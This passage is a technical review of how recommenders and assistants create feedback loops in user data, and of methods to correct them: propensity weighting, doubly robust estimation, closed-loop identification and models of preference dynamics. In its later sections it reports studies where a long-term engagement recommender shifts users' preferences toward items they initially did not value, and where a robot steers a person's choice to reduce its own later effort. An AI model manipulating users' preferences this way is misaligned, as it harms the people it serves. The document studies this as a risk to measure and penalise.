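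On real data, Sinha and colleagues calculated the share of ratings that their method flagged as affected by a recommender. It was 4% to 5% for two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, 27% for Netflix, and 28% to 38% for three MovieLens datasets. In an online music experiment, the share was 15% when people could see how often others had downloaded each song and 11% when they could not. The ordering is encouraging, but the version of the music site without download counts had no recommender either, and its share was still more than twice that for the jokes.

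Beer and wine sites also scored higher than a site for fine foods, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that drinkers may judge by the same features, such as the age of a wine. If so, the score rises when people share tastes as well as when they follow recommendations. None of these datasets includes the ratings people would have given without outside influence. The tests therefore give some support to the method as a detector of feedback, but they cannot confirm that it recovers anyone's true ratings.

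## Reweighting and randomisation

An assistant can correct for its own choices if it records each action's *propensity*, the probability with which its policy chose that action. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recorded response by the propensity of the action that prompted it, so responses to rare actions count for more.

### Dividing by the propensity

Suppose an assistant makes 100 displays, choosing topic A with probability 0.9 and topic B with probability 0.1. It shows A 90 times, and the person accepts 54. It shows B 10 times, and the person accepts 6. A has nine times as many acceptances as B. Dividing each count by the topic's propensity, the probability of showing it, gives $54/0.9=60$ for A and $6/0.1=60$ for B. Each result estimates how many acceptances the topic would have received if it had been shown all 100 times, so this log contains no evidence of a preference.

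*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general argument for weighting each logged response by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it enters the log. A response with a one-in-ten chance of being logged gets a weight of ten when it is logged and contributes nothing otherwise, so on average it counts once. The weighted total is therefore unbiased for any policy, provided that no propensity is zero.

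In the example, dividing acceptances by displays would give the same 60% for both topics. Weighting is more useful when the propensity changes as the assistant learns. Suppose people accept an option half the time. The assistant tries it once with everyone, then tries it again with probability 0.9 after an acceptance and 0.1 after a rejection. The average of the per-person acceptance rates is 0.4, because people who happened to reject it first rarely get another trial. Dividing each second response by its propensity gives the correct average of 0.5.

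Reweighting also makes the estimates more variable. If someone rejects the option, then gets an unlikely second trial and accepts it, the two responses score 0 and 10, which average to an estimated acceptance rate of 500%. The weighted estimates are right on average across many people, but this one is useless as a model of that person.

In the example with two topics, the standard error of the acceptance rate is about 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, since the log holds only ten responses to B. These figures are for the *self-normalised* version, which divides by the sum of the weights. The plain version divides by the number of displays and has a standard error of 0.24 for B. If B appeared 15 times and the person accepted 9, the plain estimate would be 90%, while the self-normalised one would still be 60%. Schnabel and colleagues note that self-normalising adds a small bias but often reduces variability.

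They tested both versions on a complete table of film ratings, revealing about 5% of the ratings in a way that imitated people's habit of rating films they like. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films and had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films and had a true average error of 0.026 stars. An unweighted test on the revealed ratings estimated these errors as 0.011 and 0.173, so it ranked the worse predictions first. Both weighted versions recovered the true errors to three decimal places.

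That test used the true propensities. They are known when an assistant chooses at random, but a film site where people pick what to watch has to estimate them. Chen and colleagues point out that the weighted estimate is unbiased only if the propensities are right, and that checking them in complex settings is an open problem.

### Weights from the assistant's own user model

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan apply this method to a recommender that retrains repeatedly. They unroll the loop into a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. At step $s$, the recommendations $A_s$ affect the ratings $R_s$. Both affect the fitted user model $\hat\Theta_s$, which sets the probabilities of the next recommendations, $A_{s+1}$. The person's true preferences $\Theta$ affect every rating.

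In this graph, earlier data can influence $A_s$ only through the previous user model, $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$. It is therefore enough to weight each rating by

$$\frac{1}{P(A_s\mid\hat\Theta_{s-1})}.$$

The platform already computes this probability when it picks a recommendation. Krauth and colleagues contrast this with earlier corrections for recommenders, which often used probabilities based on user characteristics such as age, or needed a long observation period to estimate how often each item appears.

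Many recommenders never show a person the same item twice. Once an item has appeared, its propensity is zero at every later step, so reweighting can't correct for its absence. For those later steps, Krauth and colleagues use the rating the person gave when the item appeared. This requires that people would respond to an item in the same way at any time, that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others at the same step, and that every item had some chance of appearing at some point.

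If the platform makes one recommendation per step and there are $N$ possible pairs of user and item, the weight at step $t$ of a rating from step $s$ is

$$W=\frac{N}{N-s}\left(t-s+\frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{P_s}\right),$$

where $P_s$ is the probability that the platform would recommend that pair at step $s$. Take one listener and four songs, of which the service has played two. If it picked the first song purely at random, that song's rating has a weight of 4. If the song had a 70% chance of being picked, the weight is 2.3, and if it had a 10% chance, the weight is 8. Plain inverse weights for those two cases would differ by a factor of 7 instead of 3.5. Once the service has played every song, all the weights are equal, because no selection remains to correct.

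In two simulated environments, the correction improved both the predicted ratings and the ranking of items compared with ordinary retraining, but training on randomly chosen items did better than the correction in most cases. In a third simulation, with 3,000 users, 1,000 items and 20 training ratings per user, the mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with the new one.

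That simulation was fairly favourable to weighting, since an item near the top of a user's ranking was only ten times as likely to appear as one near the bottom. A real recommender that picks a few items from millions would have far smaller propensities and far more variable weights. The simulated users also had fixed tastes.

The correction had mixed effects on how similar users' recommendations became. In an environment built from MovieLens ratings, ordinary retraining made recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced this effect. In a reimplementation of Chaney's simulation, both the correction and training on random data made recommendations more alike. Feedback can therefore sometimes keep recommendations more varied, perhaps because a model that has learned less about which items people generally like recommends a wider range of items.

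### Whether the unweighted estimate is biased

Krauth and colleagues state that ordinary retraining gives a biased estimate of preferences because it treats dependent ratings as independent. They argue that the probability of a rating given everything before it differs from its probability given the current recommendation alone.

A user's responses are statistically dependent, but this doesn't establish the bias. In the earlier example of the music service, half of the users always accept 80% of jazz tracks and the other half always accept 20%, so one response helps to predict the next only because it indicates which group the user probably belongs to. The model estimates this unknown taste, and for any given taste the probability of the ratings is the product of their individual probabilities, the same product that ordinary retraining uses. The causal graph has the same structure, since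 only the current recommendation and the true preferences affect a rating.

The claim therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the response model cannot represent the true process, or that the choice of items depends on something outside the log. It is also true in a narrower sense, because averages from adaptively collected data tend to be too low in small samples, but that bias shrinks as long as every option keeps receiving responses.

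Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger version for a related problem, in which the training examples and the cases that matter come from different distributions. No method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor if the response model is correct, but the weighted version can be the best available if the model is misspecified. The theorem assumes independent training samples, so it does not directly cover an assistant's log, but the reasoning still applies. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the basic result to Shimodaira (2000).

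Suppose the assistant gives answers at detail levels 2, 5 and 8 to the person whose satisfaction is $-(x-5)^2$ at level $x$, and fits a straight line to the satisfaction scores. If it chooses level 2 with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each, the line has a slope of about +0.5. If it chooses level 8 with probability 0.8 instead, the slope is about −0.5. Inverse propensity weights make all three levels count equally, so the slope is zero in both cases. Two copies of the assistant with different early habits would then agree, although their model would still be wrong.

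The improvement in the simulations could come from a model that was too simple or from having only 20 ratings per user. Either way, the improvement does not show that the unweighted estimate would stay wrong with more data if the response model were right.

### Adding a prediction to the weights

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a prediction of how the person would respond and uses weights only to correct its errors. If $\hat m$ is the predicted acceptance rate for topic B, $e_t$ is the propensity of B at display $t$ and $y_t$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, each display contributes

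$$\hat m+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=B\}}{e_t}\,(y_t-\hat m).$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{a_t=B\}$ is 1 if the assistant showed B and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction for B is 0.5 in each of the 100 displays. The six acceptances are each 0.5 above the prediction and the four rejections are each 0.5 below it, so the differences sum to 1. Multiplying this sum by 10 and dividing by 100 gives 0.1, which is added to the prediction to give an estimate of 0.6, as before.

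The standard error falls from 0.24 with plain weighting to 0.16, because the weights multiply the prediction's errors instead of whole responses. A bad prediction of 0.9 would still give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.18. Even a perfect prediction could not reduce the standard error below about 0.15, because the log contains only ten responses to B.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is reliable if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If the log wrongly recorded a propensity of 0.2 for B, plain weighting would give $6/0.2=30$ acceptances per 100 displays, a rate of 0.3. With a correct prediction of 0.6, the prediction errors cancel and the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.6. If both the propensities and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

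### Confidence intervals for adaptive logs

An unbiased estimate can still have a misleading margin of error. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, consider an experiment with two equally good options. The first half assigns them evenly, and the second half gives 90% of trials to whichever looks better. The plain average for each option is biased downward. Inverse propensity weighting removes that bias, but the resulting estimates don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume. An option that is lucky early on gets many later trials and a precise estimate, while the other gets few trials with large weights, so its estimate varies widely from run to run.

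Their remedy gives less weight to the doubly robust scores from periods when the option was unlikely. The simplest version weights each score in proportion to the square root of the propensity, so each period contributes about the same variance regardless of how the run went. Responses with propensities of 0.1 and 0.9 then differ in weight by a factor of 3 instead of 9. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but as the data grow, the bias disappears and ordinary confidence intervals become valid.

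The guarantee requires that propensities do not shrink too quickly. In the simulations, the policy had to give each of three options a probability of at least $\tfrac13 t^{-0.7}$ at trial $t$. When one option was clearly worse, it received only about 50 of 100,000 trials, yet the intervals still had roughly the right coverage. Over 300 interactions with a single user, this rule guarantees each option only about five trials on average, so these intervals suit questions about populations better than models of one person.

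Reweighting does not work when the history fully determines the policy's next choice, because every propensity is then 0 or 1. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, study one such class of algorithms, which always pick the option with the highest sum of average result and uncertainty bonus. They derive a formula for the bias of the plain average, which could be used to correct it. For UCB1, the standard algorithm of this type, when options are tied for best, going from a thousand trials to a million reduces the ratio of bias to standard error by only about 30%. A larger uncertainty bonus also reduces this ratio, but halving the ratio roughly quadruples the total loss from choosing worse options.

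Misspecified models cause a more basic problem. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), valid inference is possible when an algorithm's long-run behaviour settles into a predictable pattern. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that standard algorithms may never settle if their response model is wrong. In the paper's examples, the policy keeps oscillating or is itself path-dependent, ending up in different places in different runs.

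Weighting corrects the average in such cases, but the intervals Guo and Xu build on it are valid only if the propensities settle. Hadad and colleagues' method can give valid intervals for an option's average response even if the propensities never settle. Guo and Xu also find that gradual rules are more stable than rules that always take the apparent best option. If two options look almost equally good, a gradual rule gives each about half of the trials, whereas the other kind can switch completely because of one response.

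Simulation can also produce intervals. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) reports intervals up to 50% narrower, with the largest gains for options the experiment did not favour. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) fits a simulator to the log and runs the policy in it many times. This gives an interval for the policy's expected average reward, which depends on both how the policy learns and how people respond. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the simulator and needs no propensity weights.

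Simulated runs come close to the thought experiment of restarting an assistant with the same person. An operator could use them to see how often early luck leads to a different user model. But the simulator draws responses to each option from a fixed distribution, so it can reproduce path dependence caused by selection but not by changes in the person.

### The cost of random data

All of these methods need the assistant to keep trying options that look worse. The harm can be small. For the person who accepts 80% of short answers and 60% of long ones, an assistant that picks a style at random one time in ten gives an unnecessary long answer about once in 20, which loses one acceptance per 100 answers. If the assistant never explores, at least 12% of such people get long answers permanently. They lose 20 acceptances per 100, which averages to at least 2.4 per 100 across everyone. Exploring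 therefore loses less than half as many acceptances as never exploring. This comparison assumes that a bad answer is only a nuisance, but in medicine one bad answer could outweigh many good ones.

A *hold-out group* exposes fewer people to the loss from randomisation. If an operator gives 1% of users a random style every time, each of them accepts 10 fewer answers per 100, but the average loss over all users is 0.1 per 100. The group's responses can be analysed without weights, but its members get a worse service for as long as they stay in it.

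*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a large dataset of this kind from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset records 1,186,059 random displays to 27,285 people, an average of 43 each. The total is plenty for testing a recommender across a population, but if the videos covered 20 topics equally, there would be only about two responses per person on each topic.

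The published group is also not a random sample of users. The experiment began with more than 200,000 people picked at random, and the researchers kept only those who saw at least ten random videos. Each list of recommendations had the same chance of including a random video, so heavy users were more likely to be kept.

Exploration can also benefit people who did not take part in it. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that, in a three-month study at one of the largest short-video platforms, exploration helped the recommender discover new and little-known videos, and this wider choice improved users' experience in the long run. An ordinary comparison would miss much of this gain, because the recommender would offer the discoveries to the control group too. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could benefit only from discoveries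 among its own videos.

If tastes drift, exploration has to continue indefinitely. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) studies an experimenter who wants to know how much better or worse each option currently is. Old responses become less informative as conditions change, so the experimenter has to keep testing every option, even if the same one is always best. With no drift, halving the width of the confidence intervals takes about four times as much testing of inferior options. With strong, steady drift, it takes about eight times as much, because narrower intervals need more responses and make old ones useless sooner.

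### Control groups that share a model

A control group is a poor comparison if its assistant learns from the other group's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test of a recommender that favours recent content. Users in the treatment group engage more with recent items, and their responses also train the control group's recommender. The test therefore gives a biased estimate of the effect of switching everyone to the new recommender.

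The most direct remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's data, but this is often infeasible. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the shared data instead. An additional model predicts the probability that each data point would appear in each group, and the main models use these probabilities as weights in training. A control user's response to a recent video would then count for more in the treatment group's model than in the control group's, since the treatment recommender produces more such responses.

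### Influence that the weights leave in place

Weights change how much each response counts, but they don't change the response itself. Suppose a person's true rating of every film is 3 stars, but seeing a predicted rating of 5 leads them to give each film 4. Any weighted average of these ratings is still 4. The same problem arises if the person accepts topic A more often because the assistant labels it "recommended for you". The weighted acceptance rate correctly describes how the person responds to A with the label, but an assistant that treats it as their interest without the label has a biased user model.

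Randomisation can help if it also covers whether the assistant displays its prediction. If the assistant hides the prediction at random one time in ten, it can treat showing a film without a prediction as a separate action, and the ratings for that action estimate the person's unaided judgement. The model can then account for the anchoring effect, which reweighting the choice of films alone cannot achieve.

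Changes in the person cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant plays jazz 90% of the time, and this steadily raises the share of jazz tracks a person accepts from 40% to 60% over a year. The weighted estimate for the year is about 50%, which matches neither their initial nor their final taste. When items cannot appear twice, the correction by Krauth and colleagues assumes that responses do not change, and their graph has no arrow from recommendations to later preferences. They suggest adding time to the response model. The resulting model could track the rise, but it would predict the same rise if the assistant had played no jazz.

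Chen and colleagues note that most corrections for recommenders deal with only one or two biases, although several usually occur together.

### Weights for whole histories

If a person's response depends on everything the assistant has shown them, an analyst has to weight whole histories to estimate how that person would have responded to another policy. To calculate a history's weight, the analyst divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps.

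Suppose the log comes from a policy that shows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the analyst wants to evaluate one that shows them equally often. Each display of A multiplies the weight by $0.5/0.9=0.56$, and each display of B multiplies it by $0.5/0.1=5$. The mean weight is 1, as it should be, but the mean squared weight for one step is

$$0.9\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^2+0.1\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2\approx2.78.$$

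After ten steps, the mean squared weight is $2.78^{10}$, or about 27,000. Roughly 27,000 logged histories therefore provide as much information as one history from the even policy, and histories from a million users would provide as much as about 37. About 35% of the logged histories contain only displays of A, each with a weight of 0.003. A few histories with many displays of B determine most of the estimate.

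*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this problem the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. Doubly robust estimates reduce the error but do not stop it from growing with the horizon. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) proves that if outcomes can depend on the whole history, the smallest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the two policies become more and more alike. The growth can be slow when the policies are similar. For example, evaluating a policy that shows A 80% of the time from the same log gives a mean squared weight of only 2.9 after ten steps.

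A summary of the past can also prevent the growth. If a person's response depends only on the current display and the one before it, the analyst needs weights only for pairs of displays, and the mean squared weight stays at 7.7 however long the log is. Kallus and Uehara show that the error generally grows only polynomially when the log records a state that contains everything relevant about the past. For user models, that state would have to include the person's current tastes and habits, which the log does not record. The analyst can always use the entire history as the state, but the weights are then the same as the original ones.

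A single person's log contains only one history, which adds another difficulty. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), also by Kallus and Uehara, shows that one long history can be enough if the process has such a state and its rules stay the same. If the rules change, evaluation is feasible only for policies similar to the one that produced the log. Even with fixed rules, a history that has reached lock-in no longer visits the states an analyst needs to compare.

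A hold-out group can avoid these weights by producing the histories directly. If 1,000 new users receive A and B equally often for ten steps, the operator learns about as much as from weighting 27 million histories under the 90/10 policy. But the group has to start before recommendations have changed its members' tastes. If an assistant has already raised someone's acceptance of jazz from 40% to 60%, switching them to random recommendations will at first correctly measure 60%, and their taste may never return to 40%. Kuaishou showed random videos to people who were already receiving personalised feeds, so past recommendations may have affected how they responded, even though they didn't affect which random videos were shown. Switching off X's algorithm had no clear effect on the opinions of people who had already been using it.

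To measure what an assistant has changed, an operator has to assign people to the hold-out group before they first use the assistant, and keep them there for as long as the change might take. Even these people may arrive with tastes that other recommenders helped form.

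## Modelling the person and the assistant's influence together

To estimate what someone would like today if the assistant had treated them differently for the past year, an analyst needs a model of how the assistant changes the person. Reweighting cannot provide this estimate. The model's *state equation* describes how the user state changes from one step to the next, including the effect of the assistant's action. Its *response equation* describes how the recorded response depends on the current state and the action.

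### Two equations for one listener

Let $\theta_t$ be the share of jazz tracks that a listener would accept in week $t$, and $a_t$ the share of that week's music that is jazz. Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the service labels its jazz tracks "recommended for you" and 0 otherwise. A simple pair of equations is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+k(m-\theta_t)+b\,a_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=\theta_t+c\,\ell_t+v_t.$$

Here $m$ is the level the listener's taste would return to without any jazz, $k$ is the speed of that return, and $b$ is the effect of exposure. The label shifts the recorded acceptance rate $y_t$ by $c$, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are random disturbances. Removing the label lowers the acceptance rate at once, while a taste built up by exposure fades over many weeks after the exposure stops.

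Suppose there is no label, $m=0.4$, $k=0.1$ and $b=0.025$. If the service plays 80% jazz, the listener's acceptance rate rises from 40% and settles at 60%, where exposure adds two percentage points a week and the listener's own tendency removes two.

An analyst who leaves out the influence term can fit this history perfectly by setting $m$ to 0.6. The fitted model describes someone who was always going to end up accepting 60% of jazz tracks. It predicts that the rate will stay at 60% if the service cuts jazz to 20% of its music, when it would actually fall to 45%.

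Adding the term does not solve the problem if the service always plays 80% jazz, because $m=0.2$ with $b=0.05$ fits equally well. The jazz share has to vary in a way that does more than track the listener's taste. If the service measured acceptance precisely and set $a_t$ equal to $\theta_t$, many combinations of $m$, $k$ and $b$ would still fit the data.

### Fitting the equations

The analyst never sees $\theta_t$ and has to infer it from noisy responses. Suppose the model's estimate of the listener's taste is 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the listener then accepts 15 of 25 jazz tracks, a rate of 60% with a standard error of about 10 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives a new estimate of 52%. With 80% jazz, the state equation predicts 52.8% for the following week.

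This calculation assumes that $m$, $k$, $b$ and $c$ are known. To estimate them, the analyst repeats it with different values and keeps the ones that make the recorded responses most probable. To predict the effect of another policy, the analyst starts from the latest estimate of the state and runs the equations forward, using the new policy to choose the actions. For a listener at 60%, the correct model predicts 58.5% one week after a cut to 20% jazz and about 50% after ten weeks.

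A realistic model has to track tastes for many kinds of item. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, analyse the equations

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=u_t^{\top}Cx_t+z_t,$$

where $x_t$ is a list of numbers describing the hidden preferences and $u_t$ describes the recommended item. The item appears in both equations because it changes the preferences and also determines which of them the rating measures. The method regresses each rating on products of the current item and earlier ones, so it can detect, for example, that last week's jazz raises this week's rating of jazz. If the items are random and the effects of old ones fade, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the length of a single history. Their bound for other sequences treats the items as fixed in advance, which a recommender that reacts to ratings does not satisfy.

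In ordinary linear systems, engineers can design the part that estimates the state separately from the part that chooses actions. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues explain in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) that this separation fails when the observations depend on the interaction between state and action. For a recommender, the item that would please someone most may reveal little about how their tastes have changed.

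### Closed-loop identification

Control engineers have long had to learn how a machine works while a controller is reacting to it, a task they call *closed-loop identification*. A thermostat turns the heating up when a room gets cold, so strong heating and low temperatures often occur together in its records. Someone who didn't account for the thermostat might conclude that heating cools the room. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture from Linköping University, Enqvist explains that feedback correlates the input with past disturbances, and that closed-loop data may contain too little information to single out one model.

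If a music service chooses songs based on a listener's past acceptance, an outside change in mood can look like the assistant's influence. Suppose that jazz has no effect on the listener's taste, but moods last, so half of any deviation from the usual acceptance rate carries over to the next week. For each point that acceptance rises above its usual level, the service plays one point more jazz the following week. After a good week, the listener therefore hears more jazz and also tends to have another good week. A regression of each week's acceptance on that week's jazz share gives an effect of 0.5, although the true effect is zero.

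The *direct method* fits a model to the inputs and outputs as if there were no feedback. According to Enqvist, it still converges on the truth if the data are informative enough and the model can describe the real system, including its disturbances. In the example, the model would have to include the persistence of moods. The policy drops out of the likelihood under the same condition, that the response model is correct. Without feedback, engineers can often simplify the disturbance model and still estimate the effect of the input correctly, but with feedback this usually biases the estimate. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that the bias remains even with infinite data. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, show how to set up the disturbance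 model so that the bias does not arise.

Enqvist gives a formula for the size of the bias $B$ at each frequency:

$$|B|^2=\frac{\lambda_0}{\Phi_u}\cdot\frac{\Phi_u^{e}}{\Phi_u}\cdot|H_0-H|^2.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the underlying noise, $\Phi_u$ is the strength of the input, and $\Phi_u^e$ is the part of the input that comes from noise fed back through the controller. The last factor measures how far the assumed disturbance model $H$ is from the true one, $H_0$. The bias is therefore small if the disturbance model is accurate, little of the input comes from feedback, or the input is strong compared with the noise.

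Outside variation in the input therefore reduces the bias. If the service adds random changes to its jazz share, with the same variance as the changes caused by feedback, the false effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With nine times that variance, it falls to 0.05. If the service records the random changes, the *two-stage method* can remove the remaining bias. It first estimates how the random changes affected the jazz share, then relates acceptance only to the part of the share they caused, which is unrelated to moods. The resulting estimate is less precise than the one the direct method would give with a correct disturbance model.

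### Learning how preferences shift

Many studies write the state equation by hand. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), for example, how a recommendation changes a person's preferences depends on how much they already like that kind of item. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume that preferences move towards what is recommended. They show that a bandit algorithm that wrongly treats preferences as fixed can still learn them under certain conditions, but that algorithms that explore less can polarise preferences.

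Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, learn the dynamics from logs instead. A neural network takes a history of recommendations and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the person's next preferences. A response equation, assumed to have a known form, converts this distribution into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it recommend items to a simulated user, draw the user's choice from the model, add the recommendations and choice to the history, and repeat.

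They tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, produced by a mixture of recommenders. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy given the recommendations they expected. Even when its response equation was somewhat wrong, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true dynamics. It also predicted how preferences would develop under random recommendations, a policy missing from its training data.

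Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalty depends on how much the person would have valued the same items with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Whether those are the right preferences to protect depends on what influence is acceptable, which estimation can't settle. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

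| Recommender | Valued by current preferences | Valued by initial preferences | Valued by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by leading people to items that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

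A real operator would have to calculate the penalty with the learned model. Recommenders trained that way behaved much like those in the table, and the learned model ranked them in the right order. But its errors were larger for the recommenders without a penalty, which it rated too favourably and which an operator most needs to detect. For the long-term recommender in the table, the value under current preferences exceeds the value under random recommendations by about 8.6. The learned model estimated this gap at about 3.5, so it detected the shift but greatly understated it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward shifting preferences, so the results do not indicate how often real recommenders have that incentive.

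### Helping someone who is still learning their tastes

An assistant can also change what people know about their own tastes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among several options. In each round, the person requests an option, the robot decides which one to provide, and the person learns how rewarding the provided option is. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards. The relevant user state is the person's experience so far, which depends partly on the robot's choices.

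Suppose someone knows that they enjoy half of all folk tracks. They would enjoy 80% of jazz tracks, but they don't enjoy the first one they request. Their average for jazz is now zero, so they request folk from then on. A robot that assumes people know their own tastes might play whatever they have requested most, or the latest request if there is a tie. This person would then never hear jazz again. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can permanently fail someone who always requests the option that has seemed best so far.

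A robot that accounts for the person's learning can avoid this by continuing to play every option, though less and less often. The person's average for jazz then recovers, and their requests change. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss falls to zero under this strategy if the person most often requests the option with the best average so far.

Their simulations used four options, 50 rounds and five rules that a learning person might follow. One simulated person requested the best option so far nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. A robot with the right model of this person raised their total reward by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew their own tastes lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five rules, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help. A robot with the wrong model of learning could also do harm. One trained to help someone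 who used Thompson sampling lowered the first person's total reward by 2.18.

People who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a request after a good result and switches after a bad one will never stop making mistakes alone, but their requests reveal every reward. With the right robot's help, they can in theory do as well as the best possible learner. In the simulations, their loss with help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided rule.

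People's knowledge of their own tastes also depends on how varied their experience has been. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that new experiences add little when they vary in the same ways as earlier ones. For example, if a service plays only jazz with piano, neither the listener nor the service can learn whether the listener likes the jazz or the piano.

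### A robot that teaches

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) fit a state equation for human learning to data from real people. The hidden state is a person's understanding of a task, such as how a robot arm moves. A neural network predicts how this understanding changes after each observation, and the response equation assumes that people choose roughly the best action given their current beliefs. Fitting both requires working out the best action for every possible belief, so the researchers simplify the arm's physics and the person's goals enough to calculate that action directly.

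In simulations, the robot took randomised actions so that the data covered many ways in which its behaviour could affect learning. It then planned with the fitted model and corrected simulated people's misunderstandings faster than they learned alone. In another simulation, the robot had the information that only one of three trays had enough room, while the person wanted to use a different one. The robot changed the person's mind because this reduced the help it had to give later, even though its objective did not include changing the person's mind. A model of influence can therefore help an assistant steer people as well as understand them.

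In the study with real people, 12 participants first provided data by steering a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten others then steered an arm that drifted to one side, both with and without teaching, in which the robot modified their commands. The robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. Participants' commands were closer to ideal with teaching ($p=0.001$), although they did not feel that they had improved or understood the arm better.

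The first group had practised without help from the robot, so using the fitted model meant assuming that people learn from exaggerated movements in the same way as from ordinary ones. The improvement supports that assumption for this task. Each condition involved only about three minutes of practice, and the researchers measured performance during the lessons, so the experiment does not show whether the learning lasted.

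### Changing preferences in systems of 2026

Recent work on personalisation pays much more attention to changing preferences, but it usually doesn't treat the assistant as a cause of the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models detect that a user's preference has changed. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For instance, a user might become a chief executive and begin to prefer direct advice to philosophical discussion without saying so. The model must choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, these usually include one that suits the old preference.

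The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. All 25 chose the outdated reply more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. On a subset of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Keeping only the relevant conversations did not help them, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Their main difficulty was therefore inferring the change rather than finding the right conversation.

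HorizonBench's state equation updates a user's preferences from their previous preferences and a life event, with no term for what the assistant said. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without being able to detect its own influence. Li and colleagues set the frequency of change using surveys of 160 people over 13 weeks, in which 17.5% of planned events preceded a large shift in related preferences. That figure is not adjusted for shifts that would have happened without the event, including any caused by an assistant. Their comparison with other benchmarks, including PERMA, Memora and STALE, covers whether events drive change but not whether the assistant does.

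*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) models change in the Amazon reviews of 99,355 people. It uses a language model to summarise each month of a person's history, then combines their current tastes, the direction of change and a prediction of the next month. It performed about as well as the strongest existing method, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641 on the main measure of ranking quality. Removing the division into months lowered its score by only 1.6%, so modelling change over time explains little of its performance.

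MEMOIR cannot attribute change to Amazon's recommendations because its input records only which items people reviewed and when. The extent of the change is also doubtful. Bae reports an average difference of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the categories a person reviewed in adjacent months, and interprets this as widespread drift in preferences. But someone with a constant, equal interest in ten categories who reviews one item a month would average 0.9 on this measure. People also rarely need to buy the same product twice, so a high share of new items is weak evidence of new tastes.

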